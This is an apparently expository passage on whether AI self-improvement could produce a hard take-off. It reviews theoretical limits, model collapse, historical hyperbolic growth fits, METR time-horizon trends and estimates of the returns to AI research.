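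The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, is a coding agent (a language model with software tools) that proposes changes to its own code. It tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of the versions that work. Its score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20 to 50 per cent. It didn't have to prove that a new version was better, so Löb's theorem couldn't obstruct it. The result is evidence that self-modification can work without proofs, but the underlying language model stayed the same, so it isn't evidence that self-modification can continue for long.

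Proofs may still have a place in practical self-improvement. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes that programs attach a proof to each change when they inspect and modify themselves, and argues that advances in verification and language models make the idea worth revisiting. Such a proof might show that a new version never sends data outside a company's network. This is a much narrower claim than saying the new version is better at AI research. A system can require a proof of this kind for every change and still use tests to judge performance.

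### Information that a program can't create

Another argument against self-improvement uses algorithmic complexity. The complexity K(x) of a file x is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Suppose that a deterministic program P runs without any input and has written a successor S after n steps. Anyone could reproduce S by running P for n steps, so a description of P and n is also a description of S. Apart from a small correction,

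K(S) ≤ K(P) + log₂ n.

After 10^30 steps, a program that receives no outside input can produce a successor only about 100 bits more complex than itself, however many generations came between them. If greater intelligence required much greater complexity, such a program could never become much more intelligent.

Greater intelligence doesn't, in general, require greater complexity. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of chess, where the best possible strategy is to search every line of play to the end of the game. A program that does this is short enough for a student to write, but no real computer could finish computing its first move. A practical chess program is far longer and plays worse. The bound on complexity therefore allows a weak chess program to write a perfect one, and the obstacle is the computing time the perfect program would need.

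The argument also requires the program to be closed, but real AI systems receive new data from users, experiments and other programs, all of which can add complexity. A stream of random numbers can also add complexity, but by itself it adds no ability. Complexity is therefore a poor measure of capability, since either can increase without the other.

The data-processing inequality concerns information about the world. Let W be some fact about the world, D the data that an AI has, and M anything that the AI computes from the data alone. If I(W; D) is the amount by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about W, then

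I(W; M) ≤ I(W; D).

An AI whose data contain no information about how a coin landed can't work it out by thinking for longer. Nor can it work out the result of an experiment that existing data don't predict. Self-improvement therefore can't replace all observation of the world. If far superhuman ability depends on such results, an AI can't reach it before they arrive.

But information counts in the inequality even if nobody can use it. The product of two 300-digit primes determines both primes, so in this sense anyone who has the product already has all the information about them. Calculating the primes adds nothing to I(W; D), yet a machine that could do so quickly would break much of the encryption in use today. In much of mathematics and programming, the answer also follows from the problem but is hard to find.

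Learning can produce such gains too, for example in games. Hutter notes that programs can learn the best strategy for tic-tac-toe by repeatedly playing against themselves. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way in 2017, on a much larger scale. Starting with only the rules and no human games, it overtook Stockfish, then the leading chess program, after about four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. Everything it learned followed from the rules, so by the data-processing inequality it gained no information, yet it improved from random play to playing far better than any person.

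AlphaZero could simulate its game perfectly, and the rules determined the result of every game. AI researchers can test whether code runs faster in a similar way, but finding out whether a new drug works in patients requires giving it to patients and observing the results. The argument from information is therefore weakest for software research and strongest for abilities that depend on slow observation. To derive a minimum crossing time from it, someone would have to show how much new information the crossing requires and how quickly an AI could collect it.

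### Models trained on their own output

Language models allow a more specific version of the argument, because developers can train a model on text that an earlier model wrote. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) gives a simple result about this. Let Q be the probability distribution of the first model's output, and let R be the distribution of a successor trained to predict that output. With unlimited samples, the average loss of the successor is

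H(Q) + KL(Q ‖ R).

The first term is the unpredictability of Q, which the successor can't change. The second measures how far R is from Q and reaches its minimum, zero, when R equals Q. The best possible imitator is therefore an exact copy, and repeating the process a thousand times still gives the same model.

With a finite number of samples, copying makes the model worse. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a rare fact and the successor learns only from 1,000 texts. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the fact. If the successor never produces the fact, no later generation can recover it from the texts alone. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this kind of degeneration, known as model collapse, a critical obstacle to sustained self-improvement. It also finds that most self-improvement loops without outside help soon level off.

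Outside data can prevent the decline, even if the amount in each round shrinks. In a simple model, each successor learns from a mixture in which a share α comes from the true distribution and the rest from its predecessor, so each round multiplies the gap between the model and the truth by 1 − α. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1 per cent of the original gap remains after 99 rounds, and the gap eventually closes. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap never falls below half its original size. The 2026 paper on compressors gives a general condition of this kind, in which each correction can be arbitrarily small as long as the corrections add up to infinity.

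These results apply to a model that imitates everything its predecessor wrote. Developers usually select the better answers first, which changes the distribution that the successor imitates. Suppose a model answers a kind of question correctly 20 per cent of the time, and a checker accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones. Then 43 per cent of the accepted answers are right. If each successor reproduces the accepted answers exactly, the share rises to 69 per cent after the second round and 87 per cent after the third, because each round triples the odds of a right answer.

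The checker can be another copy of the same model if judging an answer is easier than finding one. *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* proves a related theorem that models get better results by checking their own reasoning as they work on a problem, provided the checker's errors stay within certain limits.

Errors that always favour the same wrong answer are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose the checker in the example always accepts one particular wrong answer, which initially makes up 1 per cent of the total. That answer grows by 11 per cent a round relative to right answers and outnumbers them after 29 rounds. Selection also can't help with a problem the model never solves, because there is no right answer to keep.

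The theorems thus rule out self-improvement by unfiltered imitation, a method nobody would expect to produce a hard take-off. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* considers whether other methods also face an absolute barrier. It proposes an "introspection threshold" rather than an impossibility theorem. Self-improvement by a system below the threshold might stay partial, need outside support or break down, while a system above it may be able to keep improving without people. If such a threshold exists, the levelling-off of today's self-improvement loops is weak evidence about systems above it.

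### The cost of further intelligence

Some sceptics think that each further gain in intelligence takes disproportionately more work than the last, a conjecture known as the "hard intelligence hypothesis". They infer that take-off would be slow, because each generation of AI would need longer to produce the next. This follows only if the work required grows faster than the AI's capacity to do it.

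Suppose that an AI at capability level A does A units of research a day, and that the next unit of capability takes one unit of research when A is 1. The table shows four ways the research needed for the next unit might change with A.

| Cost of the next unit | Time for one unit at A = 100, compared with A = 1 | Rise from 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| constant | a hundredth | 7 days |
| proportional to √A | a tenth | 61 days |
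| proportional to A | the same | 2.7 years |
| proportional to A² | 100 times | 1,370 years |

Further gains require more effort in the last three rows, but they take longer only in the last row. The second row would count as a hard take-off under a six-month limit, even though a unit of capability takes ten times as much effort to gain at level 100 as at level 1. As with Bostrom's recalcitrance, the hypothesis can't determine whether a take-off would be hard unless it specifies how quickly the required effort rises.

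Computational complexity theory might offer a way to estimate the missing rate. For many optimisation problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, every known exact method takes exponentially longer as the problem grows, at least in the worst case. If each extra city doubles the work, a thousand times as much computing power adds only about ten cities. AI research would face the same difficulty if improving an AI were equivalent to solving such a problem exactly.

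In the late 1980s, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training even a network of three artificial neurons is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have none known. Companies nevertheless train networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, because they don't have to handle every case and will accept a network that works well even if it isn't the best possible.

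In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine has a fixed time to find a short route and receives a reward equal to 1 divided by the length of its best route. A route 1 per cent longer than the shortest gets 99 per cent of the maximum reward, and finding one may take far less work than finding the shortest route and proving that no other is shorter.

Worst-case theorems don't show that typical problems are easy. Modern encryption relies on problems that seem to be hard in nearly every case, and some steps in AI research might be like that. To argue against hard take-off on this basis, someone would have to state the task of improving an AI as a precise problem and show that both typical cases and good approximations are hard to solve or find. Even then, a result about how the required computation grows as problems become indefinitely large might not apply to the limited range between human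 level and far superhuman level.

Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another is faster on all but a finite number of inputs, by as wide a margin as one likes. This result from complexity theory appears to favour endless improvement, but the problems are specially constructed, and no general method finds the faster programs. Schmidhuber cites the theorem in his account of improvements that a Gödel machine could never prove useful.

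### Faster minds and more intelligent ones

In all these arguments, greater capability could mean doing the same thinking in less time or thinking better. Hutter calls a rapid increase in computing resources a "speed explosion" and distinguishes it from an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. To compare the two, he imagines a society of software minds in a simulated world and asks what they and people outside would notice if the simulation received more and more computing power.

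| Use of the extra computing power | Seen from inside | Seen from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Run the minds and their world faster | Nothing changes, except that the outside world slows down | Events become too fast to follow |
| Run only the minds faster | More time to think about each observation | Better decisions in the same time |
| Add more minds | Individuals are no more intelligent | The society may make discoveries faster |

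In the first case, the inhabitants experience no explosion. People outside see one at first, but soon they can't understand what is happening. Hutter adds that a highly advanced society would probably compress its information, and that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. He concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable from either side.

The time limit in a hard take-off is measured on the outside clock, so a speed explosion could be enough to produce one. If a simulated research institute runs 1,000 times as fast as people, it gets through 500 years of work in six months. Its discoveries could arrive faster than a government can respond, even if its members are no more intelligent than human researchers and notice nothing unusual. This counts as far superhuman AI if the upper level refers to how much a system achieves in a month, but not if it refers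 to solving problems that people could never solve at any speed.

The second case in the table is closer to AI research, because faster minds would still have to wait for physical experiments. The faster they thought, the less information they would get from the outside world for each hour they experienced. Hutter suspects that limited information limits what a mind can do, though he considers this much less clear than the limit that computing power places on how much information a mind can use.

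He also considers an intelligence explosion on a fixed amount of computing power implausible, even if algorithms improve. That would rule out a software-only hard take-off, but he doesn't estimate how much algorithms could improve. A small fraction of the software improvement that Davidson and colleagues think is possible might be enough for one.

Hutter's work with Shane Legg includes a mathematical upper limit on intelligence. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and score an agent by its average performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. The score lies between 0 and 1, and an idealised agent called AIXI has the highest. No computer can run AIXI, but real agents can come closer and closer to its score.

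At face value, an upper limit on intelligence makes an intelligence explosion impossible. A change of scale can turn an approach to the limit into growth towards infinity, as with Ord's mean time between failures, but Hutter doubts that this would be a real explosion. He also suggests two reasons why the limit might matter little. Small differences near the limit could decide which agents survive or hold power, just as fractions of a second decide a race. And people might be so far below the limit that they would experience the rise as an explosion anyway.

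How far any system could surpass people depends on where people stand on the scale. If they score half as much as AIXI, no system can score more than twice as high as they do. Hutter suggests that people might then be able to record a much faster society and understand it in slow motion. If they score a thousandth as much, a thousandfold rise remains possible. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the maximum but says he can't rule it out. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because the weights on the environments are incomputable.

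## What past growth curves can and cannot show

Some researchers estimate how fast AI will improve by fitting a curve to past data and extending it into the future, without modelling what causes the growth. They rely on past data because the theorems of logic and computation do not establish a rate. The method is older than the debate about AI, and its best-known forecast was for November 2026.

### The population doomsday of 2026

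In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Their growth law was

dN/dt = sN^(1+B),

where N is population, s sets the pace and B measures how strongly the percentage growth rate rises with population. The growth exponent p is 1 + B. They argued that people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster instead of running short of resources.

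The best fit put B very close to 1. Population is then roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, and it doubles whenever the remaining time halves. The curve typically differed from the estimates by only about 7 per cent. The three authors put the uncertainty in the asymptote's date at 5.5 years, and jokingly chose Friday 13 November, von Foerster's birthday, as the exact day.

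The hyperbolic curve continued to match world population for decades. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was above the curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. But the growth rate had already peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, and it then fell by half, according to Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). The hyperbola implied a growth rate of about 13 per cent by 2019 and a population of around 50 billion by 2023, when the actual population was 8 billion.

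The change did not show in the level of population for a generation, because the level adds up all past growth. The growth rate therefore gives an earlier sign that a singular curve is failing. The uncertainty of 5.5 years did not cover such a failure, because it measured only the scatter of the data around the curve, on the assumption that the same law would continue. The law stopped holding because women had fewer children, about 2.5 each by 2015–20 compared with 5 in the early 1950s. Ord's result on generation times rules out the asymptote in any case, because children take years to grow up and have children of their own.

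The hyperbola also fits less of the past than it seemed to. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko (2025) refitted the data from 10,000 BC to 2023 and found that the hyperbola applies only from about 1700 to 2000. Before then, population followed a slower curve with its asymptote in 3130. A statistician with perfect records in 1690 would therefore have predicted a date eleven centuries later than the asymptote of the curve that was about to begin. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. He now forecasts a population peak in 2030, but this is also an extrapolation, because he gets it by replacing the asymptote with a smooth maximum, using a formula from quantum physics.

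### Kremer's explanation

The economist Michael Kremer proposed an explanation for hyperbolic population growth in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). His model assumes that every person is equally likely to have a useful idea, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to population. It also assumes that any extra food soon leads to extra people, which keeps income per person at subsistence. Population then grows in step with technology, so its percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's law with B equal to 1.

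Kremer tested it on population estimates going back a million years. Using data up to 1960, he estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. Unlike the curve alone, his explanation also shows where the law should fail. Once richer families choose to have fewer children, extra output no longer produces extra people, which breaks the loop.

A small change in the assumptions removes the asymptote. Kremer adapted his model from one that the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988, in which population and technology also speed each other up. But in Lee's equations the growth rates depend on the logarithms of the two quantities, so the solutions are double exponentials, as Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

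### Roodman's model with random shocks

Roodman applied the hyperbolic law to the world's economic output, which has slowed less than population. He also added chance. An ordinary curve fit treats the error in each observation as separate, but a plague or a lucky invention changes everything that follows. His model therefore applies small random shocks continuously, using mathematics developed for share prices. In simplified form,

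percentage growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shock,

where Y is world output and δ allows for the steady loss of things already built or learned.

Roodman prefers the fit to data from 10,000 BC to 2019, which puts B at 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. When the model starts from output in 2019, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, though Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible but not inevitable.

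The median projected date of the explosion depends somewhat on the data. Adding three much older observations moves it to 2041, and adding them while also using annual rather than ten-yearly figures after 1950 moves it to 2060. Chance matters far more over long periods. Among twenty simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC, one explodes by 3000 BC and others still have not by AD 5000.

These ranges all assume that the equation is right. To test it, Roodman fitted the model only to data from before a given date and checked where the next observation fell among the simulated futures. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and four observations since 1990 were unusually low. The nineteenth century therefore seems to have broken with earlier history, while recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies. Since the model errs in both directions, its probability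 of 1 in 10^69 deserves little weight.

Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He doesn't expect infinite output, but he thinks the economy could accelerate greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse.

Even if output followed the fitted curve, the explosion would be slow by Christiano's test. Without shocks, and with B at 0.55, each doubling takes 32 per cent of the time left before the asymptote. If the asymptote is in 2047, a four-year doubling ends in 2038 and the first one-year doubling begins in 2043. Any smooth hyperbola completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins unless B is above 2, which is far higher than either Kremer's or Roodman's estimate.

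### What the ancient data can support

The case for a long hyperbolic trend depends on growth having accelerated well before the Industrial Revolution. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel found very little evidence of such early acceleration. Most premodern figures are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

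Changing a single population estimate can turn a speed-up in growth into a slowdown. Standard estimates put world population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. These imply a doubling every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,140 years in the second, so growth sped up. If the true figure for AD 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, the doubling times become 1,670 and 2,030 years, and growth slowed down.

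Roodman checked whether errors of this kind affect his result. When he lowered all the figures, the oldest by almost two-thirds and recent ones hardly at all, the median date moved to 2050. When he raised them in the same way, it moved to 2043. The fitted date is therefore fairly robust to errors that all run in the same direction, but the check does not cover an error in one period that creates or hides an acceleration.

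Some of the data were also estimated by assuming part of the theory they are supposed to test. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* uses a series by the economist Brad De Long and finds that growth rates have risen roughly in line with the size of the economy. De Long estimated ancient incomes from population growth by extending a relationship observed after 1800. Roodman rejects that method, but he fills gaps before 1500 by assuming that income rose along with population.

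Garfinkel thinks a one-off change around the Industrial Revolution explains the growth record at least as well as a continuous hyperbola. In a detailed reply to his post, a commenter accepts that population estimates for AD 1 are too uncertain to show acceleration before 1500, but objects that the alternative, a series of separate exponentials, needs more parameters and fits badly after 1500, where the data are best. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls accelerating growth a reasonable but ambiguous fit.

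Part of the dispute is about definitions. Garfinkel mainly tests whether growth rates rose in proportion to the size of the economy (B = 1). In a comment on the same post, Roodman replies that any B above 0 gives an asymptote if the curve continues, so rejecting B = 1 does not rule out singular growth.

The choice between these models has large consequences. In 2000, Robin Hanson fitted a sum of exponentials to two million years of economic output. Based on how much faster each era grew than the last, he suggested that output in the next era would double in a matter of days. His forecast has no asymptote, but output doubling that fast would grow a thousandfold within weeks. The forecast rests on only a handful of past transitions and on the guess that another will follow the same pattern.

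### Super-exponential curves for AI

The same dispute has returned over METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, came with a forecast that extended the trend in this horizon. In one version of the forecast, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the horizon grows faster than exponentially.

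If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the curve reaches infinity after ten times the length of the first doubling, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. AI reaches a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of human work, in 34 months if it starts at 15 minutes and in 41 months if it starts at one second. Starting with a horizon 900 times shorter therefore adds only seven months. It would add 44 months if every doubling took 4.5 months.

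In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), a physicist who writes as titotal objected to this insensitivity and argued that the curve had little theoretical support and fitted the past poorly. Extended backwards from a doubling time of 4.5 months, the curve implies that the previous ten doublings took seven years, but at the average pace in METR's records they would have taken a little over five.

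The forecasters had reason to expect shorter doublings. Going from one-day to two-day tasks may require new skills, but someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new ones for a two-year project. Also, an AI that could match people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon. These points support some acceleration, but they don't determine the 10 per cent figure or show that the acceleration has begun. The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and revised their model.

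Even a correct forecast of the asymptote might be weak evidence about a hard take-off because, as Ord points out, an infinite horizon could simply reflect perfect reliability.

### Where the trends stand

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated that time horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Later estimates of the doubling time are closer to four months, including 4.2 months from the UK AI Security Institute, which used a stricter threshold of 80 per cent success.

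The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. If five points still correspond to one doubling of the horizon, the horizon is doubling every 4.3 months, which agrees well with the direct estimates.

Progress has been faster since 2024 on both measures. On the index, though, it has been steady since then, which looks more like a single speed-up than continuous acceleration. Two years of data are not enough to rule out a gradual acceleration.

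The time horizon no longer helps much in deciding between the two. In 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", which is already the limit of what METR thinks it can measure reliably with its current tasks.

An invented example shows what this ceiling conceals. Suppose that the horizon rises from 15 minutes to 16 hours in two years, which is six doublings. Three curves match both endpoints exactly:

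| Each doubling, compared with the last | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent longer | 2.7 hours | 16 hours | 67 hours | 222 hours |
| the same | 2 hours | 16 hours | 128 hours | 1,024 hours |
| 10 per cent shorter | 1.4 hours | 16 hours | 733 hours | 20 million hours |

During the first two years, both outer curves stay within 40 per cent of the exponential, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide. Two years later, the fastest curve is about 20,000 times as high as the exponential, and it reaches infinity after another three months. Nearly all the evidence that could distinguish the curves lies above 16 hours.

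None of the three curves necessarily produces a hard take-off. If human-level AI corresponds to a horizon of 128 hours, a further thousandfold rise takes almost ten years on the slowest curve, 40 months on the exponential and 13 months on the fastest. If a hard take-off means that this rise takes at most six months, only the fastest curve can produce one, and only if AI reaches human level at a horizon of about 20,000 hours (ten years of human work) or more.

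A longer record would narrow the choice of growth curves only if the causes of growth stayed the same. For example, even perfect data from the exponential first stage of Kendiukhov's model would not reveal the singular growth that follows.

### Sudden jumps without a feedback loop

All these curves assume smooth growth, but AI could jump ahead of its trend without improving itself. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* distinguishes such a jump from an intelligence explosion and describes several ways it might happen.

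AI capability could jump suddenly when a missing part is added. For example, a simulation of a human brain that is 99 per cent complete might do almost nothing useful until someone adds the last 1 per cent. A jump could also happen if few breakthroughs remain. If human-level AI needs only one more, that step has to cover the whole remaining distance, whereas if it needs a hundred, each can be small. A jump could also begin at human level, if developers already own far more computing power than the first such system needs and can immediately run it faster or in many copies. The same post doesn't estimate how often such jumps occur.

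AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) examined 38 technological trends to estimate how often progress had jumped abruptly. It measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Ten events clearly produced a jump of more than 100 years on at least one measure, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain jumps.

The large jumps had different causes, and none of them required a technology that improved itself. Nuclear weapons released far more energy per kilogram than any chemical explosive because they used a different physical process. A new class of materials raised the temperature record for superconductors in 1987. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was far larger than any earlier ship because its designer wanted it to carry enough coal for a voyage to Australia. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, completed the same year, was a jump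 because a cable must span the whole ocean before it can carry any messages across.

AI Impacts found an average of about one large jump per thousand years of each trend. At that rate, a single measure of AI would have about a 1 per cent chance of jumping in any decade. The rate is probably too high for an ordinary trend, because the researchers chose many of their cases after hearing that a jump might have happened there. But AI has many measures, and if 50 of them each had this chance independently, the chance that at least one would jump in a given year would be about 5 per cent. Most such jumps would matter little by themselves. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was a commercial failure, and decades passed before anyone built a larger ship.

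This base rate is also for hundred-year jumps, but a much smaller jump could be enough for a hard take-off if AI is already improving quickly. If capability doubles every four months, a thousandfold rise normally takes 40 months. Compressing it into six months would put AI less than three years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts did not count jumps worth less than ten years, so its survey doesn't show how common a three-year jump is.

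## Measuring the feedback loop in AI research

Curves fitted to past progress don't show how much of that progress AI itself caused. To find out, researchers have to measure how much improvements in AI speed up research and how much the extra research improves AI. Nobody has yet measured the whole loop directly. Existing estimates combine figures from separate studies, and some of those figures are assumptions.

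### Two growth rates and their ratio

Researchers usually estimate the returns to research, r, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles twice a year while effort doubles once a year, r is 2.

The method follows from Jones's equation. Let g_A be the growth rate of efficiency and g_R the growth rate of research effort. According to the equation, g_A itself grows at the rate

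λg_R − βg_A.

If efficiency has been growing at a constant rate, this expression is zero, so g_A/g_R equals λ/β, which is r. Cunningham and colleagues think the method works for the past, because algorithmic progress has been fairly steady, but they don't expect it to work if AI speeds up progress.

For example, suppose that λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, and that effort has long doubled every two years and efficiency every year. The ratio correctly gives 2. Then a hiring boom makes effort double every year. Efficiency growth responds slowly, so the ratio immediately drops to 1. It rises to 1.2 after a year and 1.8 after five years, although the true returns are 2 throughout.

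The method fails completely once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Research effort is then proportional to efficiency, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1 whatever the returns are. Observers would instead have to measure how g_A changes, since in this case it rises only if r is above 1.

Research effort is also hard to measure, because it combines people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending. This weighting is correct if companies minimise their costs, because an input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. Another option is to subtract the growth in input prices from the growth in total spending, but no existing price index suits AI research, where computing prices fall quickly but wages don't.

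### Estimates from chess to language models

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys ways of estimating Jones's equation and warns that the results can be highly uncertain or unreliable. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses the 2024 paper's estimates for several kinds of software. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) later gave a new figure for computer vision and one for language models, which Tadepalli includes in a comparison of published estimates.

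| Field | Returns to research, r | Range | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision, newer estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | – | Erdil and colleagues |
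| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Erdil and colleagues |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 | – | Erdil and colleagues |

Eth and Davidson's best guess for r in AI software is between 1 and 4. The upper part of this range depends heavily on judgment. They think improvements after the main training run could raise r by a factor of up to two, and new capabilities, which efficiency figures miss, might plausibly double it again. They also get a value of about 4 for algorithms in general by comparing a 28 per cent yearly gain in efficiency with a 7 per cent yearly rise in programming jobs and computer science degrees. They advise treating this estimate with particular caution.

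The data have several weaknesses. For computer vision, research effort is the number of people who published papers on vision and deep learning, which ignores any change in the average researcher's ability. The vision figures also measure the compute needed to train a system, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. The programs for chess, linear programming and logical formulas don't rely on deep learning, the basis of today's leading AI.

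Computing power also grew throughout the periods studied, so the returns on a fixed stock of computers could be considerably lower.

Agreement between reports is weaker evidence when they rely on the same data, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) notes that both it and Eth and Davidson's report draw heavily on the same estimates from 2024. The evidence supports the modest conclusion of *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that a software-driven explosion is possible, but it doesn't establish that r is above 1.

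Tadepalli's own estimate, from late October 2026, concerns the efficiency of running AI. It relies mainly on the falling price at which open-weight models, which anyone can download, reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, Tadepalli finds that the computing power needed fell by a factor of 3.2 a year. Because this figure comes from a few models over a short period, Tadepalli pools it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowers the yearly gain to a factor of 2.5.

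Staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates gives returns of 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Without the pooling, the central estimate would be 1.36.

In Tadepalli's model, learning the exact growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24 per cent. The growth of METR's time horizons, one of those five, accounts for almost none of the uncertainty, so METR's March 2026 correction of its recent horizons should make little difference.

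### A calibration of the present loop

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is while people still do much of the research. They multiply the returns to research by two elasticities, and progress keeps accelerating without extra outside inputs if the product exceeds 1. The calculation has three lines:

- **Returns to research: about 1.** The paper assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a figure for pre-training that Anson Ho and colleagues published in 2024. It also assumes that research effort triples, because staff and experimental computing power have each grown at roughly that rate.
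- **Response of capability to efficiency: about 6.5.** The paper defines capability as the exponential of the Epoch index. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then adds 0.065 points to the index, and a doubling adds 4.5 points.
- **Response of research effort to capability: unknown.** The paper therefore works out the value it would need, which is 1/(1 × 6.5), or 0.154. Each extra point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

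To compare this threshold with experience, the paper uses a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown a clear benefit from AI in engineering. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4).

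The loop's strength is then 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, where 0.087 is the natural logarithm of 4, divided by 16. Research effort would have had to rise about twelvefold over the 16 points for the loop to reach the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger.

The result depends on how fast efficiency is growing. Another estimate in the paper, which covers all stages of development and not just pre-training, is that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, the returns to research become ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1, and the threshold falls from 15 to 7 per cent a point. The table gives the strength of the loop for different gains over the 16 points.

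| Rise in research effort over 16 points | Rise per point | Loop strength if efficiency grows threefold a year | Loop strength if it grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2 per cent | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 4 per cent | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 9 per cent | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 12 times | 17 per cent | 1.01 | 2.12 |

A fourfold rise therefore puts the loop well below the threshold in one column and above it in the other. But tenfold growth in efficiency is hard to reconcile with a response of 6.5. If both were right, better algorithms would add 15 points a year to the index, and training runs, which have grown four- to fivefold a year, would add another 9 or 10. Epoch AI measures a total rise of only about 14 points a year.

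Tenfold growth would fit the index better if the response were about 4. The figure of 6.5 could be too high, because it comes from comparing models with different amounts of training, and the larger ones often have newer algorithms too. With a response of 4 and returns of 2.1, the threshold is 12 per cent, so a gain of 9 per cent is again below it. There is too little information about training runs since 2024 to tell which combination is right.

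The 9 per cent figure is also doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain is very likely too high. The staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, but the 16-point gap is between two other models. Total research effort also rises by less than staff productivity, because research needs computing power too. If labour accounts for a third of research spending, a fourfold gain for staff raises research effort by about 59 per cent. The loop's strength is then 0.19 with threefold growth in efficiency and 0.39 with tenfold growth.

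However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase in the gain per point. Suppose the first ten points raised research effort by half and the last six raised it from there to four times its starting level. The gain over the last six would then average 18 per cent a point, above the 15 per cent threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a second way to estimate the missing elasticity. They treat a more capable model as equivalent to more copies of a weaker one. The elasticity is then the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by γ, which measures how well quality substitutes for quantity. Older studies imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach an elasticity of 0.154, a company would have to spend just over half of its research budget on running AI researchers if γ is 0.3, and even the whole budget would fall just short if γ is 0.15. There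 are no public data on what companies spend on this, and the estimate of γ combines studies of different tasks and generations of models.

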